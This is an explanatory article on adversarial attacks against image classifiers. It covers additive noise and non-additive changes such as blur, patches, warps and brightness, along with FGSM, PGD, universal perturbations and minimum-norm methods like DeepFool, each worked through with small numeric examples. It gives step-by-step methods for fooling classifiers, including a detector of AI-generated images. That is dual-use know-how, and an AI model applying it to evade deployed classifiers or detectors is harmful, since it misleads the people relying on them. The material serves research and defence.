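# Additive and non-additive adversarial attacks on images

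## What an adversarial image is and what makes a perturbation additive

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually very little, so that a neural network gives a wrong answer about it. In the standard demonstration, shown in lecture slides from MIT, a network labels a photograph of a pig "pig" with 91% confidence. After a noise pattern multiplied by 0.005 is added, the same network labels the result "airliner" with 99% confidence, although the photograph looks the same to a person. Most attacks on images likewise compute a noise pattern and add it to the pixels. Others blur the picture, shift its pixels slightly, recolour it or paste something over part of it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes all such attacks as evasion, meaning that the attacker alters the input at the time of use without changing the trained network.

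Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" for these images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They reported that they could make one from every sample they tried, on every network they studied. The effect of a perturbation depends on more than its size. On a set of handwritten digits, random noise that made the digits barely readable to a person still left about half correctly classified, while computed perturbations about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

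### From pixels to a gradient

A computer stores a greyscale image as one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a colour image as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers. The clean image, written x, is the list for the unmodified image.

A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one score per class. Training sets the function's internal numbers, called weights, and an evasion attack doesn't change them. The raw scores, or logits, can take any value. The classifier converts them to probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier returns the first class as its label.

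The loss is a single number that measures how wrong that output is. A common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. If the first class is correct, the loss here is 0.41, and it rises to 2.30 if an attacker lowers that class's probability to 0.10.

Every step from pixels to loss is smooth enough to differentiate, so a program can calculate how quickly the loss changes as each pixel value changes. The list of these rates of change is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Take an image of three pixels, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), and suppose the gradient is (3, −1, 0.5). Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. Brightening the second by the same amount lowers it by about 0.01, so an attacker would darken that one. An attack changes the image to increase the loss while the model's weights stay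 fixed, whereas training uses the same method to adjust the weights and reduce the loss on fixed images.

### What the attacker is after, and what the attacker knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t in advance and lowers the loss computed as though t were the correct label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, consider untargeted attacks weaker and leave them out. Because some wrong labels are much easier to reach than others, they report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest.

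A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and which changes are allowed. In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the target model's weights and gradients. NIST's definition also includes knowledge of the training data. NIST calls an attack "black-box" when the attacker knows little or nothing about the system, though they may be able to send it inputs and read the outputs. "Gray-box" attacks are those where the attacker's knowledge falls between these two levels.

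An attacker without the weights can also compute the image on a different network, the surrogate, and try it on the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it works because different networks make some of the same mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues altered digits to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, then fed them to a network with layers of 100 units. The second network misclassified 20.3% of them, but larger random noise caused it no errors. Carlini and Wagner treat the possibility of transfer as a reason to assume white-box access even when the model is secret.

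### Four ways to measure a change

An additive perturbation δ is a list with one entry for each pixel value, and the attacked image is x' = x + δ. The attacker has to keep every value of x' between 0 and 1 and keep δ small. Four norms are commonly used to measure the size of δ. L∞ is the size of the largest single change. L2 is the straight-line length, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L1 is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs, and L0 is the number of nonzero entries. Here are three perturbations of the three-pixel image.

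| δ | L∞ | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.03, 0, −0.04) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 2 |
| (0.04, 0.04, 0.04) | 0.04 | 0.069 | 0.12 | 3 |
| (0, 0.4, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

L∞ is the same for the first two rows because it doesn't depend on how many pixels change. The last row is the smallest of the three perturbations by L0 and the largest by every other measure. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once in L0 if any of its three colour values has changed, while others count each changed value.

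The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size allowed. Ordinary image files store 256 levels of brightness, so papers often write budgets as fractions of 255. An L∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets each value change by up to eight levels. Researchers use these norms as a proxy for human judgement, though Carlini and Wagner concede that none matches it perfectly.

### The general problem

Noise is one way of changing a picture. To cover the others, let T be any function that takes the clean image and a set of adjustable numbers θ and returns a new image, x' = T(x, θ). The untargeted attack is then

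maximise L(c(T(x, θ)), y) over all θ in Ω,

where c is the classifier, y the correct label, L the loss and Ω the set of values the attacker may use. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, a paper on defending against non-additive attacks, set the problem out in this form, with Ω chosen so that the picture keeps its meaning. Put T(x, θ) = x + θ and limit the norm of θ, and the familiar noise attack comes back. They also write out T for blur, patches and displacement. In the table, ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and the last column counts the adjustable numbers for a 32 by 32 colour image.

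| Change | T(x, θ) | What θ holds | Identity parameter θ0 | Numbers in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | x + θ | one value per pixel value | all zeros | 3,072 |
| Blur | x * θ (convolution) | a small grid of weights, the kernel | 1 in the centre, 0 elsewhere | 25 for a 5 × 5 kernel |
| Patch | (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p | the pattern p, its position and its size | a patch of size 0 | 147 visible colour values for a 7 × 7 patch, plus position and size |
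| Displacement | x read at shifted positions | a flow field, two shifts per pixel | all zeros | 2,048 |

Convolution replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbourhood. With weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the middle pixel of (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) becomes 0.02 + 0.40 + 0.09 = 0.51. The mask m in the patch formula is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside, so the pattern replaces the original only inside the patch. A flow field gives the position in the old image from which each new pixel's value is read. If the middle pixel's value is read from half a step to the right, it is the average of 0.5 and 0.9, which is 0.7.

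The identity parameter θ0 leaves the image unchanged, and the size of a change is usually measured from it. It need not lie inside Ω. In their blur attack, Nan and colleagues start from a uniform 5 by 5 kernel, with every weight equal to 0.04, and let each weight change by at most 0.025. No kernel in that range is close to the one that leaves the image unchanged, so every image the attack can produce is blurred, and the attacker controls only how it is blurred.

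These attacks still rely mainly on the pixel gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient for θ is the pixel gradient multiplied by the rate at which each pixel changes with each entry of θ. For added noise, entry i changes only pixel i, and by the same amount, so the two gradients are equal. For blur and displacement, the rates take a little more computation. The position and size of a patch are whole numbers and have no useful gradient, so an attacker has to guess them, search over possible values or approximate T with a smoother function.

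### Every altered image is a sum

An obvious objection is that every attack is additive, because whatever T does, the resulting image x' equals the clean image x plus a difference δ = x' − x.

The algebra is correct, as Nan and colleagues grant, but δ can be large even when the image barely seems to change. For example, a row of four pixels with a sharp edge, (0, 0, 1, 1), becomes (0, 0, 0, 1) when it is shifted one step to the right and the first pixel is repeated. The edge has moved by only one pixel, but the difference, (0, 0, −1, 0), has an L∞ norm of 1, the largest possible. A noise budget large enough to allow this shift would also let an attack turn the row into any other row, or an image into a picture of something completely different, so it no longer limits anything. In *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020)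 show a photograph of a bird warped so slightly that it looks almost the same. The warped image is far from the original in L∞, and a network labels it "sturgeon".

"Additive" and "non-additive" describe the attack rather than the image it produces. An attack is additive when the attacker optimises each entry of a noise pattern added to the image and limits the pattern's size. It is non-additive when the attacker optimises the parameters of some other function of the image and limits those parameters. Both kinds of attack could in principle produce the same x', but they differ in which images they can reach and which changes count as small.

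One can test whether a perturbation is additive by applying the same θ to two different images and subtracting the clean image from each result. Noise gives the same difference both times. A blur kernel whose weights sum to 1 gives no difference in the middle of a blank wall but a large one on a page of print. Attacks on wavelet coefficients are a borderline case, because a linear transform turns noise in the coefficients into noise in the pixels.

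### A pasted patch

Papers disagree on how to classify adversarial patches. *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (2021) puts them in a separate class from norm-limited perturbations and unrestricted examples, and traces them back to an attack that changes one pixel to an arbitrary value. Nan and colleagues count them as non-additive. *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals* (2020) writes the patched image as x + δ, where δ is zero outside a rectangle.

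For a single image x and a fixed rectangle, a patch attack can be written as either replacing pixels or adding a perturbation, so whether to call it additive is mostly a matter of notation. Inside the rectangle, any patch p corresponds to the perturbation δ = p − x, and any δ that keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1 corresponds to the patch p = x + δ. Both formulas therefore produce the same set of images. An L∞ budget of 1 doesn't limit the pixel values inside the rectangle, so the only restriction is on which pixels may change. This amounts to an L0 limit with the added requirement that the pixels form a block.

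Treating a patch as an added perturbation δ is no longer equivalent to treating it as replaced pixels once the patch moves or is reused on another image. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) optimised a single patch over many photographs, pasting it at random positions, sizes and angles, until it worked on any background. No single δ can reproduce that patch on every background, because δ is the difference p − x between the patch and the pixels it covers. The same sticker therefore produces different noise patterns on a road sign and on a table. The usual threat models for patches treat them as replaced pixels. Two defences, *CertMask* (2025) and *Concept-Based Masking* (2025), let the attacker put arbitrary content anywhere in the image and restrict only its area, which *CertMask* assumes the defender knows and *Concept-Based Masking* does not. Attacks under these threat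 models are non-additive because the attacker optimises the patch's content, and perhaps its position, within a limit on area.

### A change of brightness

Multiplying every pixel by one factor c is a clearer case. With c = 1.1, the three-pixel image (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) becomes (0.22, 0.55, 0.99). The difference, (0.02, 0.05, 0.09), is larger where the picture is brighter, so it fails the two-picture check. The attacker also has only one number to choose instead of three, which makes the attack weaker. With the gradient from earlier, (3, −1, 0.5), this brightening raises the loss by only about 0.055, because brightening the second pixel lowers the loss and cancels much of the increase from the other two. Noise with the same largest change, 0.09, can move each pixel in whichever direction raises the loss, for a total increase of about 0.4. But a person may not notice that a whole photograph is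 10% brighter, while independent changes of that size would show as speckle. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) makes this argument for attacks that apply one function to every pixel. It argues that equal pixels stay equal, so edges and shading survive and the limit on the size of the change can be looser.

How an attack behaves depends more on whether it changes pixels together than on whether it multiplies or adds. *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (2021) mentions attacks of the form x ⊙ m, which multiply each pixel by its own factor. If the attacker keeps each factor within 10% of 1, each pixel can change by up to a tenth of its value, independently of its neighbours. The result is noise under a budget that shrinks to zero in the dark parts of the picture. The attack is formally non-additive because the attacker optimises and limits the factors, but it behaves much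 more like noise than like a change of brightness.

Laidlaw and Feizi also prove that noise and brightness together can produce images that neither can produce alone. Suppose the noise budget is 0.03 in L∞ and c can vary by up to 10%. Brightening the three-pixel image by the full 10% and then adding 0.01 to the first pixel gives (0.23, 0.55, 0.99). Noise alone cannot produce this image because the third pixel has moved by 0.09, and brightness alone cannot because the first pixel has grown by 15% and the others by 10%. The proof requires only one pixel bright enough for the change of brightness to exceed the noise budget, which here means any value above 0.3. Zhang and colleagues combine displacement and noise in the same way, moving the pixels first and then adding δ, with separate limits on the noise and on how far neighbouring shifts may differ.

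## Computing noise within a fixed budget

An attacker who has chosen a norm and a budget ε looks for the noise δ that raises the loss most without exceeding ε. The loss of a large network depends on all the pixel values at once, in a way too complicated to maximise exactly, so attackers approximate. The cheapest approximation replaces the loss near the clean image with its tangent:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ,

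where g is the gradient at x and g·δ is the sum g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … over all pixel values. The first term doesn't depend on the noise, so the attacker only has to maximise g·δ. The best δ depends on the norm.

### The best single step

Under an L∞ limit, each entry of δ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the other entries are. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, so the best noise is ε·sign(g). The sign function returns 1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero.

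An L2 limit caps the length of the noise δ at ε. The product g·δ equals the length of the gradient g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when δ points the same way as g and has length ε, which gives δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂.

An L1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values. Moving part of the budget to a pixel value with a steeper gradient always increases g·δ, so g·δ is largest when the whole budget goes to the one with the steepest gradient, as *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) derives.

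Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, give one formula for every norm Lp. With q = p/(p − 1), and written for an attacker who wants to raise the loss, it is

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1).

On the tangent, this noise raises the loss by ε‖g‖_q, and no other noise within the budget raises it more. The exponent q − 1 controls how strongly the noise is concentrated on pixels with steep gradients. It is 0 for L∞, where steepness makes no difference, and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The table shows the noise the formula gives for the three-pixel image with gradient (3, −1, 0.5) and a budget of 0.01.

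| Norm | Exponent q − 1 | δ | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0 | (0.01, −0.01, 0.01) | 0.045 |
| L2 | 1 | (0.0094, −0.0031, 0.0016) | 0.032 |
| L1.5 | 2 | (0.0097, −0.0011, 0.0003) | 0.0304 |
| L1 | unlimited | (0.01, 0, 0) | 0.03 |

The same numerical budget allows a different amount of noise in each norm, so the last column can't be used to rank the norms. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) uses budgets of 0.03 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. Noise that changes all 3,072 values by 0.03 has an L2 norm of about 1.7 and an L1 norm of about 92, far over the other two limits.

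*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the L∞ step and named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It requires one gradient computation per image. In the paper's demonstration, a step of 0.007 was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a network trained on photographs, gave to a picture. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls the L2 version "Fast Gradient L2".

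*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the L∞ and L2 steps fall short of the best possible noise by an error of order ε². Halving a small budget roughly halves the rise in loss but cuts the error to about a quarter. A single step along the tangent is therefore close to ideal for very small budgets and becomes less reliable as they grow.

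### A score with three weights

With a linear score there is no error at all, because a straight line is its own tangent. Suppose a classifier computes

s = 0.5x₁ − 1.0x₂ + 0.25x₃ + 0.375

and changes its label when s falls below zero. For the image (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), the score is 0.2. The gradient of the score is simply the list of weights, (0.5, −1.0, 0.25), and the attacker wants to lower the score, so the best L∞ noise is (−ε, +ε, −ε). It lowers the score by ε × (0.5 + 1.0 + 0.25) = 1.75ε.

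With a budget of 0.1, the noise lowers the score by 0.175, from 0.2 to 0.025, and the attack fails. No other noise within that budget would succeed. With a budget of 0.12, the image becomes (0.08, 0.62, 0.78). Its score falls by 0.21, from 0.2 to −0.01, and the label changes.

The score reaches zero at a budget of 0.2/1.75, or about 0.114. The same calculation gives about 0.175 in L2 and exactly 0.2 in L1, where the attacker would brighten only the second pixel. Balda and colleagues prove in general that, on the tangent, no noise within a budget of ε can change the label if ε‖g‖_q is smaller than the score's distance from zero. Other attacks instead search for the smallest noise that changes the label.

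Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a linear model, a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With a budget of 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range, FGSM raised the error rate to 99%. They point out that a person can still read the digits because the images are almost purely black and white.

### Why small changes add up

A budget of 0.12 would be plainly visible in a photograph. Real attacks need much less because photographs have many more pixels. Image classifiers commonly take inputs of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours, which makes 150,528 values. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that sign noise moves a linear score by εmn, where n is the number of weights and m is their average size.

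Suppose the average weight is 0.001, several hundred times smaller than in the three-weight example. Changing every value by one brightness level, 1/255, then moves the score by 0.59, almost three times the 0.2 needed to change the label. The same change moves the score by 0.007 in the three-weight example.

The total effect of the computed noise doesn't have to grow with the size of the image. If a model for larger images has proportionally smaller weights, mn stays the same and so does the effect. But the advantage over random noise still grows, as the square root of the number of values, because most of the effects cancel when each pixel moves up or down at random. With 150,528 weights of size 0.001, random changes of one level typically move the score by about 0.0015, while the computed noise moves it 388 times as far.

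Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by counting the linear pieces a network's output passes through along a straight line. The line from a clean image to its FGSM version crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction, so the network was less linear in the direction of the attack. This is evidence against the explanation more than against FGSM, which works as long as the loss keeps rising over the length of the step, even if its slope changes.

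### Repeating the step

Goodfellow and colleagues first tested FGSM on undefended networks. With a budget of 0.25, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a budget of 0.1 produced an error rate of about 87%.

A larger budget often helped less than expected. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) attacked the Inception v3 network on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. FGSM halved the network's accuracy at the smallest budgets, but accuracy then stayed about the same up to a budget of 32/255. It fell to almost zero only near 128/255, when the noise had made the pictures unrecognisable to people as well. FGSM takes the direction of its step from the gradient at the clean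 image, and the gradient is different far from that image.

Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one, and called this the basic iterative method. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) added a random starting point and described the attack as projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack raises the loss, but the optimisation term "descent" still applies because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. For an L∞ budget, the attack runs as follows.

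1. Choose a random δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient g at the current image, x + δ.
3. Add a small step, α·sign(g), to δ.
4. Project δ back into the budget by setting any entry above ε to ε and any entry below −ε to −ε.
5. Clip x + δ so that every pixel value lies between 0 and 1.
6. Return to the second step, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

Step 4 projects the noise to the nearest noise within the budget, so the calculation depends on the norm. If the noise exceeds an L2 budget, the attacker scales down the whole pattern. If it exceeds an L1 budget, the attacker moves every entry toward zero by the same amount, stopping each one at zero. The clipping in step 5 never breaks the budget, because it can only bring a pixel closer to its clean value.

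A loss with two pixels shows what the repetition gains. Suppose noise raises the loss by

δ₁ − 0.02δ₂ + 4δ₁δ₂.

The last term makes the loss curved, because the effect of changing one pixel depends on the change to the other. The gradient is (1 + 4δ₂, −0.02 + 4δ₁), which is (1, −0.02) at the clean image. With a budget of 0.1, FGSM brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, and the loss rises by 0.062. But once the first pixel is more than 0.005 brighter, brightening the second pixel, not darkening it, raises the loss. The next table shows the iterated attack with α = 0.04, starting from zero to keep the numbers simple.

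| Round | Gradient | δ after the step | δ after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.02) | (0.04, −0.04) | (0.04, −0.04) |
| 2 | (0.84, 0.14) | (0.08, 0) | (0.08, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 0.30) | (0.12, 0.04) | (0.10, 0.04) |
| 4 | (1.16, 0.38) | (0.14, 0.08) | (0.10, 0.08) |
| 5 | (1.32, 0.38) | (0.14, 0.12) | (0.10, 0.10) |

The final noise raises the loss by 0.138, more than twice the increase from FGSM with the same budget. In the second round, the attack reverses the change it first made to the second pixel, which a single-step attack can't do.

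*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes the best noise on a curved loss as a fixed point. This noise satisfies the single-step formula, but with the gradient taken at the attacked image instead of the clean one. For L∞, each entry of the noise must then have the same sign as the gradient at x + δ. The iterated noise (0.1, 0.1) meets this condition, but the FGSM noise (0.1, −0.1) does not, because the gradient at the FGSM-attacked image is (0.6, 0.38) and both entries are positive.

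### Choosing the steps

Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel value by one brightness level (1/255) per round. Their rule of thumb for the number of rounds gives 10 for a budget of 8/255 and 20 for 16/255, enough for a value to reach the edge of the budget. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, with 7 rounds for training and 20 for their hardest test. Later attacks adapt the step size as they run.

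Taking the sign also keeps the step the same size however small the gradient is. This helps because, as Maini and colleagues note, the raw gradient at a clean image is usually too small for efficient progress. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct label.

A sign step changes a pixel that barely affects the loss as much as one that affects it strongly. This suits an L∞ budget, which limits only the largest change to any pixel, but it wastes noise when the budget limits the total. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) compared three targeted attacks on ImageNet while holding the total amount of noise equal. Iterated sign steps needed the most rounds, despite their reputation for speed.

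For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the label the network considered least likely. Untargeted attacks on ImageNet can produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another, and they wanted errors more like calling a dog an airplane. Their version made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small budgets.

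### What the extra steps gain

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues compared one-step and multi-step attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The figures are the share of 10,000 test images that a wide network still classified correctly.

| Training | Clean | One step | One step after a small random change | 7 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
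| FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

On the undefended network, FGSM left about a third of the images correctly classified and 7 rounds of PGD left 4.1%. Another 13 rounds made little difference. The second row shows that testing a network with only one step can be misleading. The network trained on FGSM images classified them better than clean ones, yet it got every image wrong under PGD. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces such a restricted set of images that the network can learn to recognise them.

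The gap between FGSM and PGD is just as wide in newer kinds of network. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) includes tests of DeiT, a vision transformer (a network that splits an image into small squares and compares them with one another). On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the largest DeiT model was 45.4% accurate under FGSM and 1.6% accurate under PGD.

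FGSM and PGD are much closer for small budgets. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compared the directions of FGSM noise and 7-round PGD noise and found that they differed more as the budget grew, while FGSM became weaker relative to PGD. This fits the ε² error of the tangent. Mądry and colleagues saw the same pattern within single images: FGSM sometimes raised the loss faster close to the clean image, but PGD always reached a higher loss at the edge of the budget. Some of their PGD noise pointed against the gradient at the clean image.

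PGD can still stop at a local maximum, where every small change lowers the loss even though better noise exists elsewhere. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different maxima, with noise patterns nearly at right angles to one another, but the final losses were very similar. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The restarts are good evidence of this for the networks they studied, but they acknowledge that a much higher maximum could exist that gradient-based attacks don't find.

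### How the norm shapes the noise

The single-step formulas suggest that sign noise should cover the whole image with changes of equal size. L2 noise should be stronger where the gradient is steeper, and L1 noise should be confined to a few pixels.

In practice, a large L1 budget can't all go into one pixel value, because no value can change by more than 1. Using a full L1 budget of 12 therefore requires changing at least 12 values. Repeating the gradient step can spread the noise further, since a different pixel may have the steepest gradient in each round.

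Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, measured the result for values of p between 1 and 2. They attacked nine networks on four image sets. To make the comparison fair, they set the budget separately for each norm, network and image set, so that every attack reduced accuracy to a third of its clean level. They measured how concentrated the noise was in a few pixels, partly with the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. They measured smoothness partly by how much blurring changed the noise.

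The noise became smoother as p rose to about 1.4, after which its smoothness levelled off. Concentration generally fell as p rose, as the formula predicts, but it peaked near p = 1.3 instead of at 1. Values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between concentration and smoothness. The best values for convolutional networks, which process an image with small sliding filters, clustered around 1.3, while those for transformers varied more and were usually higher.

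The peak near p = 1.3 comes partly from the software. Duhme and colleagues used one algorithm for p = 1 and another for every larger value. On most networks, the first changed more pixels than the second did at p = 1.01, even though the two budgets are almost the same. Adversarial training also affected the pattern, since noise with p close to 1 had to change almost the whole image when the network had been trained to resist attack. The study doesn't cover L∞, so it doesn't compare these patterns with sign noise.

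An attacker may also choose among norms. Maini and colleagues built an attack that computes the next step under L∞, L2 and L1 in every round, projects each result into that norm's budget and keeps the one with the highest loss. They used it to train networks against attacks in all three norms.

### One noise pattern for many images

The attacks described so far compute new noise for each image. The linear model's gradient is the same list of weights for every image, so one sign pattern lowers the score of all of them. A neural network's gradient changes from image to image, but one noise pattern can still work on most images.

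*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack that looks for a single δ, within a budget, that changes the network's label on at least a chosen share of images. The attack starts with δ at zero and goes through a set of training images one by one. If adding the current δ already changes an image's label, it moves on to the next. If not, it finds the smallest extra noise that would change the label, adds that to δ and projects the sum back into the budget. The projection can undo some earlier successes, so the attack passes over the set several times, until δ works on the chosen share.

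The noise δ was computed from 10,000 ImageNet pictures with an L∞ budget of 10/255. Added to 50,000 other pictures, it changed the label on between 77.8% and 93.7% of them, depending on which of six networks was attacked. These figures count any change from the network's original answer, correct or not. For GoogLeNet, noise computed from only 500 pictures, fewer than one per class, still changed the label on more than 30% of new pictures.

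The noise also transferred between networks. A pattern computed on the network VGG-19 changed the labels of at least 53% of images on each of the other five. Across all pairs of different networks, the rate ranged from 39% to 74%. Once the pattern exists, the attacker only has to add it to an image and doesn't need the target's gradient. Zhang and colleagues later extended the search to displacements shared by many images.

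One of these computed patterns changed 85% of labels on a network called CaffeNet, while random noise of the same L2 length changed only 10%. To explain the difference, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied the boundaries between labels. For each of many images, they computed the direction of the shortest route to another label. Most of these routes lay close to a small set of shared directions, so a single δ could follow many of them. A random mixture of the 100 most important shared directions changed 38% of labels on new images, almost four times the rate for ordinary random noise, which supports their explanation. The remaining gap up to 85% comes from choosing the best direction within that set.

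Such patterns are not unique. Searching with the training pictures in a different order produced patterns that looked alike but had little numerical overlap. Training on ten known patterns therefore gave only limited protection. It reduced the success rate of a newly computed pattern on one network from 93.7% to 76.2%, and repeating the process brought no further improvement.

A universal pattern is weaker than noise computed for each image, because the same δ is added to every image. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) found this for a detector of AI-generated pictures, with noise confined to a band of the image. A single pattern still made the detector accept about 35% of the fakes as real. Universal noise is also more prone to visible artefacts because it can't adapt to the image beneath it, according to *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing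 via Semantic Injection* (2026), which uses such noise to stop generative models from editing people's pictures. With budgets of 8/255 and 10/255, however, that paper's pattern was about as hard to see as noise made for each image.

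## Finding the smallest noise that changes the label

A fixed-budget attack gives a pass or fail for each image: it either finds noise within ε that changes the label or it doesn't. The second form of the problem drops the budget and looks for the smallest noise that works:

minimise ‖δ‖ such that c(x + δ) ≠ y and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

In a targeted attack, the first condition becomes c(x + δ) = t. The result is a distance for each image, measured in the norm the attacker chose. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) call such methods minimum-norm attacks in *AttackBench*.

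Knowing the smallest distance that changes each image's label is more informative than knowing only whether an attack succeeds at one budget. Suppose an attack finds L∞ distances of 0.004, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.1 for five images. We can then tell, without running the attack again, that a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) is enough for three of them and a budget of 0.05 is enough for four. A fixed-budget attack can also produce distances, but only if the attacker repeats it with different budgets and keeps the smallest one that works.

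The distance an attack finds is an upper limit on the smallest distance that changes the label, since the search may have missed smaller noise. Showing that no smaller noise exists requires a proof, which Carlini and Wagner consider much harder than building an attack.

### Three distances to one boundary

The classifier with weights (0.5, −1.0, 0.25) gave its image a score of 0.2. Images with a score of zero form a plane, which lies 0.114 from that image in L∞, 0.175 in L2 and 0.2 in L1.

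By the single-step formula, noise of size ε can move a linear score by at most ε‖w‖_q, where w is the list of weights. The smallest noise that brings the score to zero therefore has size 0.2/‖w‖_q. For L∞, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, 1.75. For L2 it is the Euclidean length of w, 1.146, and for L1 it is the largest absolute weight, 1.

| Norm minimised | Smallest noise | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
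|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (−0.114, 0.114, −0.114) | 0.114 | 0.198 | 0.343 |
| L2 | (−0.076, 0.152, −0.038) | 0.152 | 0.175 | 0.267 |
| L1 | (0, 0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

One can picture a shape growing around the clean image until it touches the plane. In L∞ the shape is a cube, which touches the plane at a corner, where all three values have changed equally. In L2 it is a sphere, which touches at the foot of the perpendicular from the clean image. In L1 it is an octahedron, which touches at a corner, where only one value has changed.

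### A penalty on size

A network's boundary is curved, and its label jumps instead of changing smoothly, so an attacker can't impose the condition on the label directly. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty. They minimised

c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t),

where L is the loss for the target label t and c is a positive constant, while keeping the pixels in range. If c is large, the solution has little noise but may keep its old label. If c is small, it reaches the target with more noise than it needs.

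Szegedy and colleagues searched over c, solving this for each value with L-BFGS, an algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. They describe looking for the smallest c that produces the target label, but c multiplies the size of the noise, so the smallest noise comes from the largest c that still works. The method would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but for a neural network it gives an approximation.

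Szegedy and colleagues compared models by the average noise, measured as root-mean-square change per pixel, that reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to zero. It was 0.062 for a linear classifier and 0.14 for another trained with a strong penalty on large weights, though the second classifier's ordinary test error was 20% instead of 7.4%. The larger noise fits the formula for a linear score, where smaller weights mean a longer distance for the same score.

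### Jumping to the nearest boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, avoided the search over c by treating the network as linear and correcting the error as they went. For a classifier with two labels and a score f, DeepFool computes the gradient g at the current image and takes the step

r = −(f/‖g‖₂²) · g.

This is the shortest L2 step that brings the tangent approximation of the score to zero. The real score is usually not zero after the step, so the attack computes a new tangent and steps again.

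An example with one pixel shows how quickly this converges. Suppose noise δ changes the score to 0.2 − δ + δ², which reaches zero at about 0.2764. The tangent at δ = 0 reaches zero at 0.2, the tangent at 0.2 reaches zero at 0.267, and the next at 0.276. These steps approach the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool multiplies the total noise by 1.02 at the end, which brings δ to about 0.282 and the score just below zero.

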